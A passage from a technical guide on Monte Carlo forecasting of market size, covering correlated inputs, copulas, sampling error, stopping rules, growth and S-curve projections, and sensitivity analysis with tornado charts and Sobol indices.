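Forecasters find correlations hard to judge, and data from a few comparable markets help little. If six markets show a correlation of 0.5 between log share and log spend, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.9. Even with thirty markets, it runs from 0.2 to 0.7. Such data also describe how share and spend vary across markets, whereas the simulation needs the correlation between the forecaster's errors. For example, if the forecaster's customer count is too low because it leaves out two-person firms, the estimate of average spend is probably too high.

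It is often easier to think about causes. In the worked market, a correlation of −0.5 is equivalent to the formula

share who buy = 10% × (spend ÷ $1,000)^(−0.25) × an independent factor

where the independent factor is log-normal with a median of 1 and a σ of 0.365. A doubling of spend per buyer then reduces the share who buy by 16%. The forecaster may have an opinion about that figure without having one about the correlation. Writing the link this way can also expose a contradiction. If the forecaster believes that doubling the price halves the number of buyers, then a price that is uncertain by a factor of 4 makes the share uncertain by at least a factor of 4, and the stated interval of 5% to 20% is too narrow.

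After this rewriting, all the random inputs are independent. Vertex42 recommends breaking a model down into independent inputs wherever possible instead of trying to correlate them, and JCGM mentions that this can simplify the calculation. The advice is good when the forecaster can name what causes the inputs to move together. If the forecaster only vaguely suspects that optimism about one input goes with optimism about the others, it is more honest to use a correlation.

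### Why raw correlation misleads

All these correlations are between logarithms. Spreadsheets usually calculate the correlation between the quantities themselves, and for skewed inputs the two correlations can differ greatly. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010) describes linear correlation as a natural measure for risks that follow a normal distribution or one of its close relatives, a group that doesn't include the log-normal.

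For two log-normals with means m₁ and m₂, the formula for the log variance of a product makes the mean of the product m₁m₂e^(ρσ₁σ₂). Subtracting m₁m₂ gives the average product of the deviations. The standard deviation of each quantity is its mean times √(e^(σ²) − 1), so the raw correlation is

(e^(ρσ₁σ₂) − 1) / √((e^(σ₁²) − 1)(e^(σ₂²) − 1))

When both inputs have the same σ and their logs are perfectly negatively correlated (ρ = −1), their raw correlation simplifies to −e^(−σ²). At σ = 2 this is −0.018, so two such inputs cannot have a raw correlation below about −0.02. The limit is this close to zero because when one input is 50 times its mean, the other is near zero, only about one mean below its own, so the fall is far smaller than the rise.

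The upper limit on the raw correlation can also be low. An input with σ = 0.42 and another with σ = 2 have a raw correlation of only 0.41 even if their logarithms are perfectly correlated. A forecaster who saw 0.41 would probably mistake the link for a moderate one.

In the example market, the raw correlation between share and spend can range from −0.67 to 0.95. A raw correlation of −0.5 corresponds to −0.71 between the logs and gives a 90% interval for revenue of $117 million to $1.37 billion. Entering −0.5 as the log correlation widens the interval to $100 million to $1.6 billion. Rank correlation avoids this confusion because it uses each value's position in the sorted list, which doesn't change when logarithms are taken. When the logs are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the rank correlation is 0.48.

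### Gaussian copulas and Iman–Conover reordering

To link two inputs, the program draws two independent standard normal numbers, e₁ and e₂, and uses z₁ = e₁ and z₂ = ρe₁ + √(1 − ρ²)e₂. The second number still has a standard deviation of 1, because ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, and its correlation with the first is ρ. For several inputs, JCGM finds the multipliers with the Cholesky decomposition, which splits the correlation matrix R into a triangular matrix and its mirror image. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the three rows are

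- z₁ = e₁
- z₂ = 0.5e₁ + 0.866e₂
- z₃ = 0.5e₁ + 0.289e₂ + 0.816e₃

The pseudocode does exactly this once the forecaster replaces the zeros in R with 0.5.

Some sets of correlations are impossible. Three inputs cannot all have a correlation of −0.9 with one another, because if the first is high and the second is therefore low, the third cannot move in the opposite direction to both. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance of z₁ + z₂ + z₃ is 3 + 6ρ, which would be negative for any ρ below −0.5. The Cholesky step fails on such a matrix, so the forecaster can use the failure to detect conflicting judgements.

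A Gaussian copula extends the method to inputs that are not log-normal. The program draws linked normal numbers as before, converts each one to its percentile, and takes the value at that percentile of the input's own distribution. If z₁ is 1.28, the first input takes its 90th percentile value, whether its distribution is log-normal, beta or a list of past values.

Iman and Conover (1982), in *A distribution-free approach to inducing rank correlation among input variables*, proposed a method that works on samples that already exist. Aggregate's *The Iman-Conover Method*, a page of software documentation, goes through it step by step:

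1. Draw a column of values for each input separately.
2. Make a reference table of the same size by copying one set of normal numbers into every column and shuffling each column.
3. Remove the correlations that the shuffling has left by chance, then mix the columns with Cholesky multipliers so that they have exactly the wanted correlations.
4. Reorder each input column so that its largest value stands in the row where the matching reference column has its largest, and so on down to the smallest.

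The method only reorders the values within each input, so every input keeps its distribution exactly. An example on the Aggregate page uses 20 draws from four log-normals with σ between 0.15 and 0.35. Shuffling alone left one pair with a correlation of 0.45, so the correction matters in a sample this small. For the pairs with targets of 0.8 and 0.4, the raw correlations were 0.85 and 0.26. According to the page, the rank correlations match the targets exactly, but the values calculated from its table are 0.79 and 0.39. The rank correlations are close to the targets because the method fixes the ranks, whereas the raw correlations also depend on the distances between values.

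The documentation of *cornode*, a function for the method in the statistical language R, advises users to check the final correlations because the target can't always be reached. In *Improvements on the Development of Correlated Input Variables for Monte Carlo Simulation*, a study for cost analysts, Henke (2021) judges the method by how close both the raw and the rank correlations come to the ones requested.

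Correlation is a poor guide to how inputs behave together in extreme cases. Aggregate shows three pairs of inputs with the same two distributions and almost the same correlation, about 0.64. The pairs form quite different patterns because their reference numbers were normal, exponential and uniform respectively. With normal reference numbers, as in a Gaussian copula, the link between inputs weakens in the extremes. At a correlation of 0.5, when one input exceeds its 95th percentile, the other also does so about 24% of the time. At the 99.9th percentile, this falls to about 5%. The difference hardly matters for a 90% interval. But if the worst case is a crash that would hit every input at once, the copula produces it too rarely, and it is better to simulate the crash as a separate event that shifts all the inputs when it occurs.

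### How far off a simulated figure can be

Two runs with different seeds give slightly different results. For the mean, the size of this sampling error follows from the log-normal formulas. The variance of an average of n independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by n. Squaring a log-normal doubles its μ and its σ, so the average square is e^(2μ + 2σ²). Subtracting the squared mean, e^(2μ + σ²), leaves the variance, and dividing the variance by the squared mean leaves e^(σ²) − 1. The standard error of the simulated mean, as a fraction of the true mean, is therefore

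√((e^(σ²) − 1) / n)

The standard error of a percentile is approximately σ√(p(1 − p)/n)/φ(z), where p is the percentile as a fraction, z is the standard normal value at that percentile, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

| Standard error with 10,000 draws | Mean | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1.03 (the worked market) | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| σ = 2 | 7.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
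| σ = 3 | 90% | 3.8% | 6.3% |

The error of a percentile grows in proportion to σ, but the error of the mean grows faster than exponentially. A percentile depends only on how many draws lie above it, so if the largest draw were a thousand times larger, the 95th percentile would stay the same, while the mean could increase several-fold. For log-normal results with σ above about 1.6, the mean settles more slowly than the ends of an interval. JCGM notes that the mean generally settles considerably faster, which is true of most measurements and of the worked market.

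The 90% figure is also misleading about a typical run. In half of all runs of 10,000 draws, the largest draw is less than 3.81 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale. At σ = 3, outcomes beyond that point contribute 21% of the true mean, so runs without any of them average only 79% of it. Many of the other runs are too low as well. A few runs with an extremely large draw are far too high, which makes the method right on average, but a forecaster who runs it once will usually get a figure that is too low. Runs without outcomes beyond that point average 96.5% of the true mean at σ = 2 and 99.7% at σ = 1.03.

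It is hard to tell from the draws alone that rare, large outcomes are missing. Programs estimate the standard error from the spread of the draws, which depends on those outcomes even more than the mean does. At σ = 3, the estimated standard error of a run without them is typically 14% or less, when the true figure is 90%. A forecaster who needs the mean of such a distribution should calculate it exactly where a formula exists. If the mean is infinite, the sample average won't settle, however many draws are made.

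### Getting more out of each draw

Latin hypercube sampling spreads the draws more evenly than simple random sampling. For 10,000 draws, the program divides each input's distribution into 10,000 slices of equal probability, takes one random value from each slice and shuffles the values. This prevents any input from having too many high values by chance. The pairing of values from different inputs is still random, which limits how much the method can improve the results.

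In the worked market, the total variance of revenue is 1.902 in units of the squared mean. The separate effects of customers and share contribute 0.194 each and that of spend contributes 1.035, for a total of 1.423. When estimating the mean, Latin hypercube sampling removes nearly all the error due to these separate effects and leaves the error due to the remaining 0.479, a quarter of the total variance. The standard error of the mean therefore falls from 1.4% to 0.7%, as if the forecaster had taken four times as many draws. By the same reasoning, the standard error falls from 1.3% to 0.7% for the median, but only from 2.2% to 1.7% for the 95th percentile. Crystal Ball already offered Latin hypercube sampling in 2002, when computing time was scarcer. The method combines well with Iman–Conover reordering, which rearranges the evenly spread values without changing them.

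Quasi-Monte Carlo methods replace random numbers with a fixed pattern, such as a Sobol sequence, that covers all combinations of the inputs as evenly as possible. With a few inputs and a smooth formula, the error falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of points, whereas with random draws it falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. The worked market's revenue is exactly log-normal, so the program can treat it as a single input and take its 0.005th, 0.015th, 0.025th percentile and so on up to the 99.995th. The average of these 10,000 values is about 0.04% below the true mean, compared with a standard error of 1.4% for the same number of random draws. The advantage is smaller with three inputs and may vanish with dozens, or if the formula contains jumps.

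Importance sampling takes more draws from the range of outcomes being studied, then weights them to correct for the oversampling. Suppose the company wants to know the chance that the market exceeds $10 billion a year. The exact answer is 0.09%, so only about nine of 10,000 ordinary draws exceed that level, and the estimate has a relative standard error of 33%. The forecaster can instead draw from distributions with medians of 6.84 million customers, a 17.1% share and $8,550 per buyer. These put median revenue at $10 billion, so about half the draws exceed the threshold. Each draw is weighted by its probability density under the original distributions divided by its density under the new ones. The weighted estimate has a relative standard error of 1.9%, and ordinary sampling would need about 300 times as many draws to match it.

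The gain applies only to the question for which the forecaster shifted the distributions. The same weighted draws give a much less precise estimate of the 5th percentile, because few of them fall near it. A badly chosen shift can also give a few draws very large weights and make the estimate worse than one from ordinary sampling. If the forecast runs in a fraction of a second, taking more draws is usually simpler.

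### When to stop

When the number of draws is fixed in advance, JCGM recommends at least 10,000 divided by the probability outside the interval, which is 100,000 draws for a 90% interval. With 100,000 draws, the standard error of the 95th percentile of the market in the worked example is 0.7%. Even in 2008, a million draws of a simple formula took an ordinary computer a few seconds, and in a test by JCGM, sorting the results took 60% of that time.

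No fixed number of draws suits every formula, so the guide also gives a rule for stopping. The program runs batches of 10,000 draws (more for very wide intervals) and records each batch's mean, standard deviation and two interval ends. From the second batch onwards, it averages each of these four figures over the batches so far and estimates the standard error of each average from how much the batches differ. It stops when twice the standard error is within a tolerance for all four. The user decides how many digits of the standard deviation are meaningful, and the tolerance is half a unit in the last of those digits.

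The market in the worked example has a standard deviation of about $940 million. If only the first digit matters, the tolerance is half of $100 million, or $50 million, and the rule takes about five batches. If two digits matter, the tolerance is $5 million and the rule takes about 500 batches, or 5 million draws. The standard deviation requires the most batches because it depends more on rare outcomes than the other three figures do. Applying the rule to the logarithm of revenue avoids this. The standard deviation is then 1.0 to two digits, the tolerance is 0.05, or about 5% of revenue, and two or three batches are usually enough.

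Two batches can also agree by chance, which makes the rule stop the simulation too soon, and JCGM admits that the rule offers no guarantee. PTB (2010), the German metrology institute, announced a later scheme that reaches the prescribed accuracy with high reliability. A cruder safeguard is to rerun the finished simulation with another seed and report only the digits that stay the same.

When a model takes hours for each calculation, even one batch of 10,000 draws is impractical. JCGM suggests taking 50 or 100 draws and assuming that the result is normally distributed. For a market forecast, it makes more sense to assume that the logarithm of the result is normally distributed. With 100 draws for the market in the worked example, the 95th percentile calculated this way has a standard error of about 16%, compared with 22% if the forecaster reads it off the sorted draws.

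Drawing more samples doesn't reduce the forecaster's uncertainty about the market. The input distributions and the formula determine the output distribution, and the simulation only approximates it. JCGM states that this stage and the summary of its results "require no further metrological information". For the market in the worked example, a hundred times as many draws reduces the standard error of the 95th percentile from 2.2% to 0.2%, but the 90% interval still runs from $73 million to $2.18 billion.

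The standard deviation of the draws divided by √n measures how precisely the simulation has estimated the mean of the forecaster's own distribution. Some people mistakenly report it as the forecast's margin of error. For 10,000 draws, that gives $681 million plus or minus $9 million, and a million draws would bring the margin below $1 million. Narrowing the forecast's 90% interval requires better information about the inputs. If research halved the log standard deviation of spend per buyer, the interval would shrink to between $120 million and $1.33 billion.

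## Projecting a market forward in time

The forecast so far covers a single year, but a company deciding whether to enter a market also wants to know how large it will be in five or ten years. Over that time, a small error in the growth rate compounds into a large error in market size. How quickly the uncertainty widens depends on whether the forecaster is unsure of the long-run trend or knows the trend but expects growth to vary from year to year. Growth is also limited, because a market can't have more buyers than there are people or firms who could buy.

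### Unknown trends and yearly shocks

Let S₀ be the market's size today and g₁, g₂ and so on its growth in each year, measured as the change in the natural logarithm. After T years the size is

S_T = S₀ × e^(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

Growth of 10% in logs multiplies the market by e^0.10, or about 1.105. If the yearly log growth rates are jointly normal, their sum is normal, so the future size is log-normal. Its median depends only on the average growth rate, but its σ depends on how growth in different years is correlated.

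A forecaster might expect an established market worth $1 billion a year to grow by 10% a year in logs, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. This forecast can be read in two ways. In the first, growth is steady but the forecaster doesn't know the rate, so the same unknown g applies every year. Total log growth over T years is then T × g, its standard deviation is T × 0.05, and the log variance grows with T². In the second, the forecaster knows the average rate and each year brings an independent shock. The log variance then grows with T, as under Gibrat's law, and the standard deviation only with √T.

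| Years ahead | Median | 90% interval, unknown trend | 90% interval, independent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.11 billion | $1.02 to $1.20 billion | $1.02 to $1.20 billion |
| 5 | $1.65 billion | $1.09 to $2.49 billion | $1.37 to $1.98 billion |
| 10 | $2.7 billion | $1.2 to $6.2 billion | $2.1 to $3.5 billion |
| 20 | $7.4 billion | $1.4 to $38 billion | $5.1 to $10.7 billion |

The two readings agree after one year but differ greatly after twenty. The correlation formula for sums gives the intermediate cases. For example, if every pair of years has a correlation of 0.5, the ten-year interval is $1.5 to $5.0 billion.

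A common mistake is to state a range for the average growth rate and then let the program draw a new rate from it every year. High and low years tend to cancel, so if each draw has a standard deviation of 5 points, the ten-year average has a standard deviation of only 5/√10, or 1.6 points. The forecaster's range for average growth was about 2% to 18%, but the simulation narrows it to between 7.4% and 12.6%. The error is easy to miss because the median is correct and the zigzag paths look more realistic than smooth ones. To avoid it, the program should draw the average growth rate once, before the loop over years, and draw only the yearly shocks inside the loop.

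Most markets have both an uncertain trend and random yearly shocks. If the trend has a standard deviation of s and the yearly shocks have one of k, the log variance after T years is T²s² + Tk², and the trend becomes the larger source of uncertainty after k²/s² years. If k is 10 percentage points and s is 5, that takes four years.

In the worked market, the mistake matters less because today's size is already very uncertain. Suppose today's revenue has its usual median of $400 million and grows for ten years at the rate above. An unknown trend adds 0.25 to the log variance of 1.0655, which gives a 90% interval of $165 million to $7.2 billion. Redrawing the rate every year adds only 0.025, which gives an interval of $195 million to $6.1 billion.

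Over long periods, uncertainty about the trend also raises the mean far above the median. The ratio of mean to median is e^(T²s²/2), where T is the number of years and s is the standard deviation of the trend. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the ratio is 1.13 after ten years and 23 after fifty.

### The random walk in logarithms

A forecaster with past data can estimate the trend and the size of the shocks together. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of technologies, using a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of cost, their model is

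yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the yearly trend, or drift, and nₜ is a normal shock with standard deviation K. The more common method fits a straight line to the logarithms and treats each year's distance from the line as temporary. In a random walk, a shock permanently changes the level from which later growth starts.

The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The forecast error is then

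τ × (μ − estimated μ) + the sum of the next τ shocks

The average of m independent changes has a variance of K²/m, so the first part contributes τ²K²/m. The future shocks contribute τK². Past and future shocks are independent, which makes the total error variance

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

This is the same split between shocks and trend, except that the data now determine how uncertain the trend is. Shocks and trend contribute equally to the uncertainty when the forecast period is as long as the historical record.

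Suppose the $1 billion market has ten recorded yearly changes, with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 10 points. For a ten-year forecast, the log variance is 0.01 × (10 + 10) = 0.2, so σ is 0.45. Using the Student's t value for ten changes (1.833) instead of 1.645 gives a 90% interval of $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion, almost exactly the same as the interval from a 5-point uncertainty about the trend.

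To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected 66 cost series, including transistors, beer and many industrial chemicals, from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database and a few other sources. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly and made hindcasts, which are forecasts that use only the data from before a past date. Each hindcast used the latest five yearly changes to forecast every later year on record, up to twenty years ahead, for 6,391 forecasts in all. To compare steady technologies with volatile ones, they divided each error by the technology's estimated K.

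The squared errors grew with the horizon almost exactly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, but they were about twice as large as predicted. Intervals from the simple model would therefore need to be about 1.4 times as wide on the logarithmic scale. This is probably because good years tend to follow good years, so shocks cancel less than they would if they were independent. The extended model adds a fraction θ of the previous year's shock to each new one, and with θ = 0.63 it matched the errors at nearly every horizon. This value of θ corresponds to a correlation of 0.45 between one year's change and the next.

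Farmer and Lafond chose θ to fit the same errors, so the match is weaker evidence than an independent test would be. A weighted average of the values estimated from the individual series was only 0.25, which their test of the error distribution rejected. Still, a single value would not have fitted twenty horizons if the errors had grown differently. The selection of technologies is a bigger limitation for market forecasting. A forecaster can't know in advance which costs will fall significantly, and the 13 excluded series include crude oil and nuclear electricity. Progress also tended to be slower than forecast at long horizons, though the difference was not statistically significant up to eleven years ahead.

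In the study, forecast errors shrank as m rose from 4 to 16, which favours using all the available history over just the latest years. Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. If markets behave similarly, a forecaster who predicts unusually fast growth should also widen the interval. However, the study covers unit costs, and revenue also depends on how many units people buy.

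One example is the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013 after falling by about 10% a year for 33 years, with a K of 0.15. For 2030, the formula gives a median of about $0.15 and a 90% interval from roughly $0.03 to $0.82, so the chance that the price will be no lower than in 2013 is about 5%. With independent shocks, that chance would be only 1.3%. This forecast has a σ of 1.03, the same as revenue in the worked market, although its data are far better.

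### From one cost to a whole system

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) estimates what the world's energy system would cost under three scenarios, using probabilistic cost forecasts for solar energy, wind energy, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water). The forecast cost of each technology depends on how much of it the world installs, so a scenario with more solar panels also has cheaper ones. Way and colleagues report that backtests on more than 50 technologies support the forecasting methods. They conclude that a rapid move away from fossil fuels would probably save many trillions of dollars, even without counting climate damage.

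A forecaster can simulate a market by letting sales lower the price and the price affect sales. This uses the historical evidence better than drawing price and quantity independently. But backtests of individual cost forecasts don't directly test the forecast of a system's total cost, which also depends on the scenario and on whether the errors in the individual forecasts are correlated.

Some shocks fade over time. In each country, the balance-of-system costs of renewable power (equipment and installation other than the main generating unit) return towards the global level over about five to seven years, according to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2025). If a country's deviation from the global level decays with a timescale of six years and new shocks keep arriving, the standard deviation levels off at about 1.9 times the standard deviation of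 one year's shock. Treating such deviations as a random walk therefore overstates the uncertainty of a country's costs far in the future, compared with the world's.

### Growth over a century

For whole economies, uncertainty about the trend matters most. *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compares a survey of experts with a statistical method based on slow movements in past growth. Its main estimate for growth in world output per person from 2010 to 2100 is a median of 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

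That standard deviation describes average growth over the whole ninety years. If that average is roughly normally distributed, output per person in 2100 would be 6.5 times its 2010 level at the median, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 32 times. Redrawing the growth rate every year would narrow the interval to 5.5 to 7.7 times, which excludes both near-stagnation and very rapid growth.

Müller, Stock and Watson's *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* fitted a joint statistical model to data from 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. Pooling the countries gave narrower forecast ranges than forecasting each one from its own history, but the hundred-year ranges were still very wide. The trend is uncertain even with 118 years of data, so a forecaster with eight years of sales figures should not claim to know a market's growth rate to within a percentage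 point.

### Growth towards a ceiling

A log-normal with a rising median eventually produces impossible results. Suppose the market in the worked example starts with 400,000 buyers among 4 million potential customers, and the number of buyers grows by 25% a year in logs, with a 10-point uncertainty about the trend. After ten years, 58% of draws have more buyers than potential customers. For a $1 billion market that grows by 40% a year in logs, with a 15-point uncertainty, the median after twenty years is about $3 trillion, and about 12% of draws exceed $100 trillion, close to the output of today's world economy.

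The logit-normal and beta distributions keep a share below 100% at a single date, but a forecast over several years also needs a path to the ceiling. Simply capping each draw lets the market grow at full speed until it stops dead. In the logistic curve, growth slows as the market fills. If L is the ceiling, Y the current size and k the initial growth rate, the growth rate at any time is k(1 − Y/L), and the solution is

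Y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The market reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, t₀. Its growth is almost exponential well before t₀ and close to zero well after it.

Suppose the worked market's revenue forecast describes a mature market, and the product launches this year. Buyers pay a yearly subscription, so revenue follows the number of users. Each draw needs three values:

- a ceiling from the usual log-normal distribution of revenue, with a median of $400 million and a σ of 1.03
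- a growth rate k of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%
- a midpoint in year 8, 10 or 12, with the same three probabilities

In each run, the program draws the ceiling, the growth rate k and the midpoint once and uses the same values for every year. If a draw has a ceiling of $400 million, a k of 0.6 and a midpoint in year 10, revenue is $19 million in year 5, $200 million in year 10 and $381 million in year 15. Averaging over all possible draws gives the following forecast.

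| Year | Median revenue | 90% interval | Chance of less than $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $18 million | $0.9 million to $185 million | 96% |
| 10 | $184 million | $27 million to $1.15 billion | 53% |
| 15 | $371 million | $68 million to $2.0 billion | 27% |
| 20 | $397 million | $73 million to $2.2 billion | 25% |

The ratio between the ends of the interval falls from about 200 in year 5 to 30 in year 20, whereas with unlimited growth it would keep rising. Early revenue is very sensitive to timing, since moving the midpoint by two years when k is 0.6 can change it by a factor of more than three. Once nearly everyone who will buy has bought, only the uncertainty about the ceiling remains. The forecast for the mature market is too favourable a guide to the company's first decade, because even in year 10 the market is more likely than not to be worth less than the $200 million the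 company needs.

The forecast for the household product in *Uncertainty in our financial model assumptions* behaves similarly. It combines uncertain values for the number of households, market share, time to saturation (five to nine years) and curve shape. In year 2, the 95th percentile of sales is about six times the 5th, but by year 10 it is 2.2 times. The curve in that example reaches its ceiling on a definite date, whereas a logistic curve only approaches it.

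The ceiling and the speed also matter for different decisions. In *Growth in a market over time*, a worked example from the risk-analysis software maker Vose Software, a retailer can spend an extra $6 million on opening a shop. This raises expected first-year sales from about 40% to about 65% of the eventual level, which stays the same. The project's expected value falls, so reaching the ceiling sooner isn't worth the money in this case.

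### Bass curves and one-off purchases

If customers buy a product only once, revenue depends on the number of new buyers each year instead of the total number of users. The Bass model, a standard tool for new products, describes this flow. If M people will eventually buy and N have already done so, then

new buyers per year = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

The coefficient p measures how readily people buy on their own, and q measures how strongly existing buyers influence the rest. The last factor is the number of people who have yet to buy, and sales fall to zero as this number does.

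With a ceiling of 400,000 buyers, p = 0.02 and q = 0.4, 8,000 people (2%) buy in the first year. In the second, 392,000 remain and the rate is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.028, so about 11,000 buy. In continuous time, sales peak at 44,000 buyers a year after ln(q/p)/(p + q), or about seven years. By year 15 they have dropped to about 6,000. At $1,000 per purchase, the market is worth $44 million a year at its peak and $6 million in year 15, although nearly everyone who will ever want the product owns it by then.

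Each run of the simulation samples M, p and q once, and can also sample an uncertain launch year. In a given year, a run with fast adoption may be past its peak while a slow one is still rising, so the spread of results doesn't settle to the uncertainty in the ceiling the way it does in the logistic forecast. Replacement purchases or price changes need their own terms in the formula.

Vose Software also models sales of a product to owners of a particular type of property, of whom there are 50,000 to 60,000. Each owner has a 25% to 40% chance of eventually buying, and each year 12% of the eventual buyers who have not yet bought do so. This is the Bass model with p = 0.12 and no imitation. With the most likely values, 55,000 owners and a 27% chance, there are 14,850 eventual buyers, about 1,780 of whom buy in the first year and 1,570 in the second. Sales decline from the start, whereas a forecast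 that assumed constant growth from launch would show them rising.

### What early sales reveal about the ceiling

It is tempting to fit one of these curves to the first few years of sales and read off the ceiling. Long before its midpoint, however, a logistic curve is approximately

Y(t) ≈ L × e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt)

Early sales data show the growth rate k and the product L × e^(−kt₀), but not the ceiling L and the midpoint t₀ separately. A market with twice the ceiling and a midpoint ln 2/k years later has nearly the same early sales. These two curves both have k = 0.5, but one has a ceiling ten times as high and a midpoint 4.6 years later.

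| Year | Users, ceiling 400,000 | Users, ceiling 4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,395 | 4,439 |
| 3 | 11,725 | 12,043 |
| 5 | 30,344 | 32,568 |
| 10 | 200,000 | 364,000 |
| 20 | 397,000 | 3,747,000 |

After five years the curves differ by only 7%, which is less than the error in many estimates of market size, yet they imply very different mature markets. A few years of sales data may therefore be enough to estimate the growth rate but not the ceiling. In *Enhancing New Product Predictions Through AI and Advanced Analytics*, a talk for practising forecasters, Hamoudia (2025) lists Monte Carlo simulation and the Bass model among the common methods for new products, and calls the lack of historical data a frequent constraint.

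Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) generated 10,000 artificial histories from a logistic curve with random noise and fitted a logistic curve to each. With data up to 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate was 0.4 times that ceiling, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 0.55 times. The bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve. Estimates of the growth rate were nearly unbiased.

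Wagenvoort obtained these results using the correct statistical model for the noise. With ordinary nonlinear least squares instead, the median estimate of the ceiling rose to 0.7 times the true value, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 20 times the true value. The average of such estimates can be far too high even though most are too low. Wagenvoort developed a correction that simulates the bias and divides it out, but it requires moderate noise of a known form and works less well on sparse, noisy data.

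It is safer to set the ceiling from the number of potential customers and their willingness to buy, then use early sales to narrow the other inputs. The simplest way to narrow them is to discard every draw whose curve doesn't pass close to the recorded sales. The remaining draws automatically pair high ceilings with late midpoints. Once the product has a sales record, drawing the ceiling and midpoint independently, as in the forecast before launch, would produce curves that contradict it.

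Records of older technologies can narrow the inputs further. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) studied 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. They found that most follow the same S-curve, a version of the logistic that approaches its ceiling more gradually. Hindcasts made when a technology had reached 5% of its eventual ceiling were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even decades ahead. Because that is the typical error, a 90% interval would be wider. They also had to widen their forecast distributions because the upper tails were too thin.

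The sample included only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling, so the factor of two applies to products that succeed. The simulation still needs a separate random draw for whether the product fails.

The most accurate curve differs from test to test. In the 120-technology comparison, the Gompertz curve, whose growth slows from the beginning, was slightly more accurate at short horizons, but its long-range forecasts were far too low. The Bass model also did poorly. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a study in which the Gompertz curve beat the logistic for fuel cells. In another, on patents for lasers and similar light sources, a random walk with correlated shocks, of the kind Farmer and Lafond used, forecast monthly counts better than the Bass model. The larger comparison deserves more weight than tests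 on single technologies, but a forecaster with no strong reason to choose one curve could draw the curve type at random along with its parameters.

The range can stay wide even with decades of data, as it does for solar power. Its growth still looks almost exponential, so Wagenvoort puts solar power at between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual ceiling, with 90% probability. Wind power's growth has begun to slow, and the corresponding range is 12% to 63%. For solar output in 2050, the thesis gives a 90% interval of 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours). Wagenvoort and colleagues later narrowed the interval to 18 to 290, with a median of about 85, similar to all the useful energy the world consumes today.

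The top of even the narrower interval is more than three times that consumption. Energy use has grown by roughly 2% a year, and at that rate it would be only about 1.7 times today's level by 2050. Cheap solar power could create new demand, but a forecaster who doubts it would create this much should also draw total energy demand and limit solar output to a share of it. An S-curve stops growth at the ceiling in each draw, but the forecaster still has to check that the ceiling is possible.

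## Finding which inputs drive the result

A company that wants a narrower forecast must decide which input to research first. In the worked example's market, the usual methods all rank yearly spend per buyer first, but the share of the uncertainty they attribute to it ranges from about half to more than three-quarters. None of these shares measures the value of the research, which depends on whether the findings could change the company's decision to launch.

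### Tornado charts and rank correlations

The simplest method changes one input at a time. The forecaster sets every input to its median, moves one to its 5th and then its 95th percentile, and records the revenue each time. Changing spend per buyer moves revenue from $100 million to $1.6 billion, while changing either potential customers or the share who buy moves it from $200 million to $800 million. Analysts draw these ranges as horizontal bars with the widest on top, and call this a tornado chart because of its funnel shape. The method takes two model runs per input, plus one with every input at its median, for a total of seven here.

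Some tornado charts show the effect of changing each input by the same percentage, such as 10% up and down. If revenue is the product of the inputs, all the bars are equally long, because a 10% change in any input changes revenue by 10%. These charts don't account for how uncertain each input is, so each bar should instead show the effect of varying an input across its own 90% interval.

Even then, the chart shows each input's effect only while the others stay at their medians. Raising the number of customers from 4 million to 8 million adds $400 million at $1,000 per buyer, but $1.6 billion at $4,000. The chart can also miss an effect completely. Suppose the company will enter a second country only if the first market exceeds $500 million. With the first market at its median of $400 million, the second country's bar has no length, even though the company enters that country in 41% of draws.

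Rank correlation avoids this problem by using the simulation's own draws, in which all the inputs vary together, and it needs no extra runs. The rank correlation with revenue is 0.80 for spend and 0.39 for each of the other inputs. But rank correlation detects only effects that run mainly in one direction. If a product sells best at a medium price, the correlation between price and revenue can be near zero even when price matters more than any other input. Chávez and Henrion (2013) add in *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* that an input can correlate strongly with the result and still have no effect on which decision is best.

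### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up the variance of the result. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) derives them from the law of total variance. For a result Y and an input X, the law is

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Here E[Y | X] is the mean result for a given value of X. The first term measures how much that mean moves as X varies, and the second is the average variance that remains once X is known. The first-order index of input i is the first term as a share of the whole:

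Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The total-effect index reverses the roles. It is the share of variance that would remain, on average, if the forecaster knew every input except Xᵢ:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

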